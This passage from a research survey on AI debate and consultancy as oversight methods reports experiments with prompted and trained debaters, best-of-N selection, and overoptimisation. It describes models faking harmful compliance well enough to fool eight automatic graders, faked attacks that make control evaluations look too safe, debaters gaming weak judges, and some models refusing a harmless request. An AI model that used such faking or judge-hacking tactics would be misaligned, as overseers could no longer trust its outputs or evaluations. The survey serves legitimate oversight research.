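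Panfilov and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Models with and without preference training faked at similar rates, turning step-by-step reasoning on or off made no significant difference, and a model's rate of faking did not correlate with its tendency to lie on another benchmark. Because the prompt offered faking as an option, these rates don't show how often models would fake unprompted, but the paper cites red-team studies by OpenAI and Anthropic that describe models appearing to go along with a forbidden request while giving a safe answer.

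In a further experiment, Panfilov and colleagues measured how well each model could write an answer that looked harmful but was harmless. They instructed the models to write such answers and ran them through eight automatic graders that researchers use to decide whether a model has given harmful help. The fakes fooled all eight graders, including two designed to check whether an answer is accurate as well as compliant. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Some models refused the request, although it asked for a harmless answer.

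To check that the errors were deliberate, the researchers took school maths problems that a model could solve, reworded them around harmful topics, and told the model to answer harmful questions with deliberate mistakes. A wrong answer was good evidence of intent because the model had already solved the original problem. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, which is another way a prompted deceiver can fail.

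They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on facts that models had presented honestly or dishonestly. On three mid-sized open models, the probe flagged over 99% of the faked harmful answers but under 5% of the answers to ordinary requests. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning detected deliberate mistakes in the maths problems about as well. However, the probe requires access to the model's weights, and it stopped working on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing.

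Experimenters who prompt a model to play an attacker are asking it to do something its developer trained it not to do, and it may respond with an attack that could never have worked. If a monitor flags the attack, the experimenter counts that as a success for the safeguards. If the monitor misses it, the experimenter may still count a success because no harm followed. Faked attacks can therefore make the safeguards in a control evaluation look better than they are, whereas faked compliance in a test of harmful answers makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

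Panfilov and colleagues did not run control evaluations, so how often this happens is an open question. A model that knows it is helping with a safety test might make a sincere effort. An easy check is to run each attack with the safeguards switched off. If an attack fails even then, its failure is not evidence that the safeguards work. The check won't catch a model that writes a working attack but deliberately makes it easy to spot.

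### Debates between prompted Gemini models

In most debate experiments, the adversary only has to defend a wrong answer to an exam question. This is less alarming than an attack, so refusal is less of a worry than weak argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets and reduced every question to a choice between one right and one wrong answer.

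In three of the sets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge could not see. A tool showed the judge whether each quotation appeared in the article. Five sets had no hidden article and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. In these, the debaters' only advantage was being a stronger model than the judge. The last set contained college-level questions with images, which both the debaters and the judge could see.

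Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater wrote four versions of every argument, and the same model picked the most persuasive one. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could handle images. All these models are now several generations old.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, though forced lying probably made that baseline easy to beat. Comparing debate with what the judge could do alone is more demanding, and the results were much less impressive:

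| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference either. Where there was an article, every judge did best by simply reading it.

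Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges when there is no hidden article, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. If they are right, debate between prompted models gave a weak judge little or no help beyond passing on facts it couldn't see.

Results with newer models have been much the same. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and no article was hidden. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of three other commercial models did not change significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

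#### Assigned and chosen answers

A real adviser usually argues for the answer it prefers, so the 2024 paper also tested the case where the model chooses which answer to defend. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then reused the existing transcripts in which it had happened to defend the answer it gave. This gave them results for open consultancy and for open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and its opponent takes the other side.

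Judges in open consultancy believed the consultant about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, it would be rewarded about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Judges in open debate rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

The model gave these wrong answers itself when asked directly, rather than being assigned them as lies, so its honesty training doesn't make it argue for them less forcefully. This makes the comparison closer to a test of whether a weak judge can catch an adviser's sincere mistakes, which it also needs to do. The questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong are presumably harder for the judge too, so the consultant's persuasiveness alone doesn't explain the low accuracy in consultancy.

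#### Stronger debaters

If debate works as its inventors hoped, judges should become more accurate as the debaters improve. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this with five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing its best argument out of four. They ran 512 single-round debates between pairs of debaters and gave each debater one Elo rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one.

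Every debater did better when it argued for the right answer. On questions with a hidden article, judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On the other questions, neither persuasiveness nor accuracy varied much. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers call the results weakly promising. An earlier experiment had found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

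Debate depends most on the finding that debaters have an advantage when they argue for the right answer, but prompting makes this finding the hardest to interpret. Truth may be easier to defend, or the advantage may be another effect of honesty training, which handicaps models when they argue for a wrong answer. A future model that had learned to deceive would not have this handicap, and an experiment with honesty-trained debaters can't show how much of the advantage would remain.

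### A critic that is free to agree

One way to avoid half-hearted lying is not to ask the model to lie. Elasky and colleagues did this by allowing their critic to agree with the proposer's answer. The critic and proposer are the same model, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is again open consultancy.

They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a computer can check. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

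| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points | Judge checked claims, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
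| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, by roughly 7 to 16 points, and had no effect on the other two. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Macro-F1 improved in three pairings, apparently not just because the critic made the judge more suspicious. In those pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Suspicion alone would have made them reject more correct answers too. It could still have raised macro-F1, because with 60% of answers correct, a judge who flips a coin scores 0.49, well above one who accepts everything, though neither can tell right from wrong.

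Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of summarising it as testimony. Both conditions held in the pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic was little or no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken.

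This rests on five pairings, so it is a plausible hypothesis more than a law, as they acknowledge. The two parts of the condition rose and fell together, so the data can't show whether one alone would be enough. The pairings that improved were also the most capable, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the condition from that of general ability.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and further rounds made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding more advocacy through a second consultant did not close the gap with debate for the pairing that had improved.

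Some debate researchers object that this isn't a test of debate, because a critic that may agree with the proposer is part of a more elaborate grading system. They say researchers working on scalable oversight need to know what happens when a player tries to lead the judge to a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal accept that their game isn't adversarial. They chose it to make the comparison with consultancy fair and to learn whether a critic improves the labels that a developer would use as rewards. They hope to train models on both this game and the zero-sum one.

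The objection still applies to anyone who wants to rely on the result for safety. In the pairings that improved, the judge rose roughly to the critic's level, with a macro-F1 within three points of the critic's. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad answer, and it rarely invented a fault in a good one. The judges therefore saw few of the invented faults that a hostile critic would produce, and their high rates of checking don't show that they would cope with them.

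### The case for prompting

Despite all this, prompting is usually the sensible place to start, because it lets researchers test many setups. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls across their nine tasks, and could change the judge, the number of rounds or the order of speakers without any training. Training a new adversary for every combination would have taken far more resources.

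Prompting also works on closed models, whose weights outside researchers can't update. Elasky and colleagues could test Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 because their method required no training. Outside researchers who want a trained adversary must often use a weaker open model, and training might not improve its deception enough to make up for its lower general ability.

The prompted model also keeps all its abilities. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other skills, so a fine-tuned adversary may lie poorly only because it has become worse at reasoning. This can't explain why a prompted adversary lies poorly.

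Other researchers can also repeat the work. They can read exactly what the adversary was told, which reveals more than trained weights would. Carro and colleagues published the code and data for their 2026 debates, and the 2024 DeepMind study included an open model, Gemma 7B, among its judges partly to help others reproduce it. Repeating a prompted experiment requires the exact wording. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, a simpler judge prompt strengthened the consultancy baseline and so halved the gain. Repeating an experiment also requires access to the model, and the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

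A protocol's score against any one adversary is an upper bound on its safety, so a protocol that fails against a prompted adversary doesn't need to be tested against a stronger one. In open consultancy, for example, the weak judges already failed without a trained consultant.

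## Adversaries strengthened by selecting among many outputs

An experimenter can use best-of-N to get more persuasive arguments from a prompted debater that lies poorly. The model writes *n* arguments for the false answer, and either the judge or a second model, prompted to predict what will persuade the judge, scores each one. The experimenter then shows the judge only the highest-scoring argument.

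Refusals, concessions and weak arguments score badly, so they are rarely selected. If a model refuses 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is less than one in 100,000. Selection also favors outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, even if no prompt describes those weaknesses, because the scores reflect them.

### How far selection can move a model

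Suppose a pool holds *M* outputs, ranked by score from 1 (the worst) to *M* (the best). The experimenter draws *n* of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the highest-ranked. The kept output has rank *r* or lower only if all *n* draws do, and the probability of that is (*r*/*M*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all the draws rank below *r* gives the chance of keeping the output of rank *r*:

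(*r*/*M*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*M*)ⁿ.

If an adversary draws one output at random from a pool of 50, each output has a 2% chance of being selected. If it draws ten and keeps the best, the top output's chance rises to 18%. The top five together have a 65% chance, and the bottom half together has about a 0.1% chance.

The usual measure of how far this moves a model from its original behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and average over the outputs that the new procedure produces. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N, it is at most

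ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) credits to earlier work in information theory. The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*, so selection quickly becomes expensive:

| Samples | Bound on KL divergence | Chance of seeing a behaviour with probability 1% | Chance of seeing a behaviour with probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
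| 20 | 2.0 | 18% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Selection can make an output at most *n* times as likely as in a single draw, because the experimenter can keep it only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it.

Training can produce much rarer behaviour than selection can. For example, a judge might believe any liar who combines three rhetorical habits, each of which appears in 1% of the model's arguments. If the habits occur independently, one argument in a million has all three, so a batch of 20 samples will almost never include one. But each habit appears at least once in about 18% of such batches. If each habit helps a little by itself, training can reinforce them separately until most of the model's arguments have all three.

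*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) combines selection and training by fine-tuning a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, so that one sample is about as good as the best of *N*. An experimenter could then apply best-of-N to the imitator and repeat the process. With *N* = 20, two perfect rounds would match the best of 400 samples from the original model, and five would match the best of 3.2 million. Real imitators are imperfect and would have to generalise to arguments that no early round had sampled, but repeated training can still compound gains in a way that selection on a fixed model cannot.

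### When more selection makes answers worse

Selection raises the score whether or not the output is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time. The judge gives correct solutions a score of 0.8 and most wrong ones 0.4, but 5% of the wrong ones have some feature that earns them 0.95. If the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, it will be correct only if at least one sample is correct and none has the misleading feature. The probability of this is 0.965ⁿ − 0.665ⁿ.

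| Samples | Average score of the kept solution | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common and is called *overoptimisation*. An experimenter who stopped at five samples would report that optimising against this judge makes the model more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with two reward models, one to supply the score and a "gold" one to represent the true objective. It found formulas that predict the gold score from the KL divergence.

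If debate works as intended, it should delay or prevent the decline. A critic who points out the misleading feature takes away its advantage.

### More persuasive debaters on QuALITY

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger selection helps or harms the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset on science-fiction stories, each about 7,000 tokens long. As in the Gemini debates with a hidden article, only the debaters could read the text, and a tool verified their quotations. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

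The researchers strengthened the debaters in two ways. With best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive of up to 32 arguments. With critique-and-refine, a model wrote several criticisms of a draft argument, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo had not read the story when it made these choices.

Combining four language models with different amounts of selection gave 20 debaters, which then played a tournament. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters swapped sides and the researchers averaged the results. They then fitted Elo ratings, in which debater 1's expected win rate against debater 2 is

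1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The rating needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions that nobody can answer.

To measure judge accuracy, Khan and colleagues had copies of the same debater argue against each other on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Persuasive debaters were better on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the right answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo choosing its best argument out of 16:

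| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo could answer 92.5% of the questions when it read the story itself, so even these debates didn't convey everything the judge needed.

The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, and best-of-N worked better than critique-and-refine. For GPT-4-Turbo, going from 16 to 32 samples did not help further. The larger run also sampled more randomly, which may have hurt the arguments, so selection might still help beyond 16 samples. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. Selection may therefore have raised accuracy mainly by improving the honest debater's arguments.

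The liar also worked under restrictions. Language-model judges prefer long arguments even when they are worse, so the researchers imposed a strict word limit to keep selection from rewarding length. The quotation tool made it harder to invent evidence, and judges became less accurate when debaters could not use it. Arcadia Alignment points out that the selection was also greedy, because the scorer was given a placeholder instead of the opponent's argument and so could not pick the lie that would best survive a reply.

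Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models, since their debaters had been trained to be honest. Dan Valentine, a co-author, adds that they tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY. He would not be surprised if human debaters who knew that their judge was a language model broke the link with strange tactics.

Later results only partly support the trend. As described above, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without significantly improving judge accuracy. The NYU Alignment Research Group, which varied its debaters' skill partly through best-of-N, found that accuracy rose with skill. But accuracy also rose in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features, so competition between the debaters may not have been the cause.

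### The opposite trend in consultancy

When Khan and colleagues applied the same selection to consultants, judges became less accurate. Selection helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that honesty training had already made the models much better at defending right answers than wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. If so, even modest selection removes some of the handicap of models prompted to lie.

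Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Let *c* be how often the judge believes a consultant who is right, and *i* how often it believes one who is wrong. Since consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *i*)/2. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge in this experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so *c* + *i* ≈ 1.8. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, *i* must be at least about 0.8, and accuracy can be no higher than about 60%. As the consultants' success rate approaches 100%, the judge's accuracy must approach 50%.

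Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge must reject one of the two debaters every time. The contrast between the two trends is therefore partly a result of using a gullible judge. Michael reports in the same talk that a later experiment with a calibrated judge still found a significant positive trend only for debate, so the judge's gullibility may not explain the whole contrast.

### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

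Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge reaches the correct verdict. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-N to every player in the game to measure whether the model that wins debates gives correct answers.

A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies with a rebuttal. The judge then answers in one word whether the solution is correct, and the proposer's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes". The instructions forbid both players from conceding. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took over 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

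They then worked backwards through the samples. In the version without rebuttals, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each solution, rank the critiques from the critic's point of view, with the one that leaves the lowest score at the top.
2. Use the best-of-N formula to find how likely a critic with *m* samples is to choose each critique, and calculate the solution's expected score against that critic.
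3. Rank the solutions by these expected scores, and use the formula again to find how likely a proposer with *n* samples is to choose each solution.
4. Add up the probabilities of the solutions that are actually correct. The total is the proposer's accuracy.

The formula gives a probability for every rank, so the researchers could use the same samples for any *n* and *m*. This let them strengthen one player while holding the other fixed, which is much harder to do cleanly in a training run.

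The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The researchers picked questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, which left room for improvement.

With no critic, selection led to judge hacking on the programming and proof questions. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 20, the weak judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. But on the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

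Adding a prompted critic reduced the judge hacking on both affected tasks. The proposer won less often, and more solutions were correct. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic as many additional thinking tokens as the debate used. Debate still did better on the programming questions and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

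### No detectable gain from a stronger critic

Surprisingly, choosing the adversarial critic's best critique out of ten made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using an unselected one. The same was true of rebuttals.

One of the researchers later proposed an explanation. Sampling more critiques has two effects: it gives a better estimate of how a solution fares against an average critic, and it finds the most damaging attack. Most of the benefit came from averaging, with little from finding the strongest attack except on programming questions with rebuttals. An invented case illustrates the difference:

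| | Score with no critique | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Correct solution | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

Without a critic, the proposer would submit the wrong solution. Averaging over the three critiques is enough to put the correct solution ahead. The strongest critique widens the lead but doesn't change which solution the proposer submits.

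Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that strong critics are useless. On some tasks, the prompted critic alone brought accuracy close to its maximum, so a better critic could add little. A strong critic might also matter only once the proposer has learned to hack the judge despite ordinary criticism, and 20 samples may be too few for that to happen. The experiment could not have detected small gains anyway, because heavier selection puts more weight on a few samples, which makes the estimates noisier.

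The average also combines opposite effects. On five of the ten programming questions, selection helped because only some of the critic's attempts found a numerical input on which the solution failed. On another question, selection hurt because even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample. This fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that a critic must know more than the judge, because if no sample contains a real refutation, stronger selection can only find a more persuasive false one.

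With reasoning switched off, the critic often claimed and withdrew several errors before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it. The experiment also covered few questions and did not vary the debaters' prompts. Its judges answered without reasoning first, although letting them reason changed little on the programming questions. Strengthening the critic looks more promising in experiments that train its weights. Kenton and colleagues trained both players and found less reward hacking than with the judge alone.

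### Turning the pressure up and down

Twenty samples cover only a small part of the range between a careless adversary and a perfect one. The 2018 digit game is simple enough to cover the whole range, and another group of researchers rebuilt it in 2026 to do so. They used one collection of pictures of digits, one of clothes, and one of animals and vehicles, and made a harder version of each by removing simple statistical differences between the classes.

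The judge sees only four of the 36 cells in a picture. In consultancy, an agent names a class, such as "7", and chooses four cells to support it. Its reward is the judge's confidence in that class, so it names the class it can best support, correct or not. In debate, the agent also names a class, but an opponent trying to lower the judge's confidence chooses two of the four cells.

The researchers varied the pressure by making the players *quantilisers*, which rank their options by expected payoff and pick one at random from the top *k*. A quantiliser plays perfectly against the judge when *k* is 1 and shows random cells when *k* includes every option. Picking from the top 5% makes any option at most 20 times as likely as it would be under random choice, which is the same limit as for best-of-20. A perfect consultant picks the best of 58,905 possible sets of cells.

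Even when it shows random cells, the agent still names the class with the highest expected score. At zero pressure, this is the class that the judge favours on average over all possible sets of cells. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the agent named the true class, with a judge that had trained on random cells and then stayed fixed:

| Pictures | Random cells | Consultancy, perfect play | Debate, perfect play |
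|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, harder version | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothes | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothes, harder version | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Animals and vehicles, harder version | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points as the pressure rose, while debate stayed roughly flat. Even at its best setting, however, debate never beat random cells by more than 2.9 points, although well-chosen cells would have let the same judge recognise 99% of the digits. The opponent apparently kept the agent from choosing the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, but did little to bring out better evidence. The researchers therefore think debate acted mostly as a regulariser, restraining extreme choices. In theory, the opponent in a debate should help the judge settle harder questions,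 but they saw little sign of that.

On five of the six collections, the judge's own accuracy under consultancy first rose and then fell as selection pressure increased. The agent first chose clearer evidence, then more misleading evidence. A trend measured under light selection may therefore reverse under heavier selection, and Khan and colleagues' upward trend in debate was measured only up to 32 samples.

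#### Judges trained for the game

The fixed judge had seen only random cells in training, so it treated evidence chosen to mislead it as if it were random. The researchers next trained new judges on the cells that the players chose, and also gave these judges the class the agent had named.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On the ordinary digits, the agent named the true class 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% of the time in debates where each side chose its two cells together. On the harder clothes, it did so 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% of the time in those debates. Debates in which the players alternated one cell at a time did worse, at 88% to 89% on the digits and 65% to 68% on the clothes, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The trained judges had mostly learned to accept the named class while penalising the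 lies they could detect, which was enough to keep the consultant fairly honest.

The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the players facing trained judges searched only a sample of the possible moves, but they suggest that much of debate's lead under pressure came from the judge's inexperience. Khan and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment also used judges with fixed weights in their main experiments, so their results may partly reflect how easy those judges were to exploit. A developer who can retrain the judge might need debate less than these experiments suggest.

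Results from pictures may not carry over well to language, however. Four random cells reveal a fair amount about a digit, but four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot. The players also couldn't argue about what the cells meant. Arguments could matter more when the judge has the evidence but lacks the time or skill to work out its implications.

### Best-of-N as a substitute for training

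Valentine considers best-of-N, with the judge as the scorer, a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts" of reinforcement learning, though he says real training would apply much more pressure. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives this some theoretical support by proving that, in a simplified setting, as outputs get longer, best-of-N comes close to the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence.

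The number of samples needed for the match grows exponentially with length, as *n* = e^(*mδ*), where *m* is the number of tokens and *δ* is the divergence allowed per token. For a 200-token argument and a *δ* of 0.05, *n* is about 22,000. At the same length, sixteen samples correspond to a *δ* of only 0.014. The theorem therefore supports the approximation for small changes to a model's behaviour, but large changes would take an impractical number of samples.

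Experiments also partly support the claim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the output and to over-optimise it, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation pressure. But the relationship between the score being optimised and the gold score was similar for the two methods. Arcadia Alignment infers that training may follow the same curve of accuracy against win rate as best-of-N, but go further along it. It acknowledges that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

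If that is right, best-of-N is most informative when it lowers accuracy. A protocol whose accuracy already falls at ten samples, as Arcadia Alignment's judge-only version did on programming, will probably do worse in training unless something restrains the proposer. Rising accuracy is much weaker evidence about how a protocol will do in training. In the invented example of the misleading feature, accuracy more than doubled with five samples but fell almost to zero with a hundred.

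Experiments with trained players suggest that the later part of the curve matters. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long answers, and a critic quickly dominated the game by writing at length until the researchers restricted what it could write. Carro and colleagues note that debaters trained with a weaker judge learned to hack it even as their mathematical accuracy improved.

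A protocol that fails under best-of-N selection might still succeed in training, so Arcadia Alignment's view that success with best-of-N is *necessary* for success in training is slightly too strong. For example, a critic that cannot compute a counterexample in ten attempts may learn to do so during training.

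## Debaters and provers trained to defend assigned answers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic, New York University and OpenAI trained models to argue better for whichever side the experimenters assigned, whether it was true or false. Later experiments mostly let the model propose its own answer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, for example, one player solved a problem and the other criticised the solution, and neither had an assigned answer to defend.

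### Anthropic's debater and judge

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a version of Claude 2 on questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Khan and colleagues also used. The judge could not see the story. For each question, the debater wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Neither argument replied to the other, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds.

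The judge read both arguments and gave each answer a *logit*, a raw score that determines its probability. The reward for A's argument was the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the reward for B's argument was the negative of that. If the judge gave A a 75% probability, the rewards were ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for A's argument and −1.1 for B's. Reinforcement learning then made arguments like the higher-reward one more likely. The reward depended only on the judge's logits, not on which answer was true.

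In the initial experiments, the judge's weights stayed fixed, and the debater learned a stylistic trick. When defending a wrong answer, it first said that the right answer "might appear to be correct" at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured the wrong one. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debater, using the debater's arguments and the known right answers, and the trick stopped being a problem.

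The table shows accuracy on 500 questions held back from training. The "blind" judge saw only the question and the two answers, and trained on the same questions as the other judge.

| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge must have become better at using the arguments. Each figure averages over the same range of debaters, from weak to strong, so the 4.6-point gain comes from training the judge, not the debater.

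Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and best-of-N made each version stronger. But when two equally strong debaters faced each other, their strength had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan suspects the models were not yet capable enough for an effect to appear.

### How NYU trained its debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael looked for the same effect in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They also used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge, but their debates had two turns. The debaters gave their opening speeches at the same time, then each gave a second speech after reading the other's first.

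Their debater was a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Such models debate badly without preparation. An interim report on the project, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), describes earlier open models that began with "Good morning, judge" and often ran out of space before reaching their main argument. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches. People had written 564 of them, and the rest were GPT-4-Turbo speeches that Khan and colleagues had selected as the best of 32.

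Next, they used a variant of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method takes two speeches that defend the same answer and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech is better. The NYU version also uses how much better it is. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the judge's expected final confidence in the debater's answer after each speech, the target probability that the first speech is preferable is

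*P* = σ(*γ*(*r*₀ − *r*₁)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and *γ* = 7.

If one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is 0.89. If the figures are 52% and 50%, the target is 0.53.

The model being trained has an implied preference of its own. Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that it writes speech *y*, and *π*ᵣ(*y*) the probability that the starting model does. The implied preference for speech *y*₀ over speech *y*₁ is

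*P*′ = σ(*β*[ln(*π*(*y*₀)/*π*ᵣ(*y*₀)) − ln(*π*(*y*₁)/*π*ᵣ(*y*₁))]), with *β* = 0.5.

Training moves *P*′ towards the target, *P*. Before training, *P*′ is 0.5 for every pair, so a pair with a target of 0.53 barely changes the model, while a pair with a target of 0.89 changes it a lot. Standard DPO would give both pairs equal weight. In a trial round, debaters trained with the judge's confidence beat those trained with standard DPO.

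To produce the pairs, the model debated copies of itself:

1. The researchers picked a question and one side as the target.
2. The target wrote two opening speeches, and its opponent wrote one.
3. The debate split into two versions, one for each of the target's openings. In each version, the target wrote two second speeches.
4. The judge scored the four finished debates. A second speech received the judge's final confidence in the target's answer, and an opening speech received the average from the two debates that followed it.

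Each such tree gives three pairs of speeches. Each side of the 1,252 questions served as the target once, which gave the researchers 7,512 pairs. They then repeated the process once with the improved model. The process didn't need an answer key because the reward was based entirely on the judge's confidence.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained to predict the verdicts and confidence of human judges. This made it harder to fool and better *calibrated* (its stated confidence came closer to how often it was right). In the interim work, samarnesen found that an untrained judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the lying debater restated the question and its own answer at the start and end of its speech. This trick had no effect on the trained judge. The researchers then kept the judge's weights fixed while they trained the debaters.

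### Winning more debates and informing the judge

After imitation training alone, the NYU debater won 31% of debates against other versions of itself. After full training it won 67%, and it beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. When two copies of the fully trained debater debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with two copies of the imitation-only version. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶ on 433 questions).

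Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants with the same method and judge. They scored the consultants' speeches in three ways to find out which part of debate helps:

| Format | What the judge reads | Average accuracy | Did accuracy rise significantly with training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% | No |
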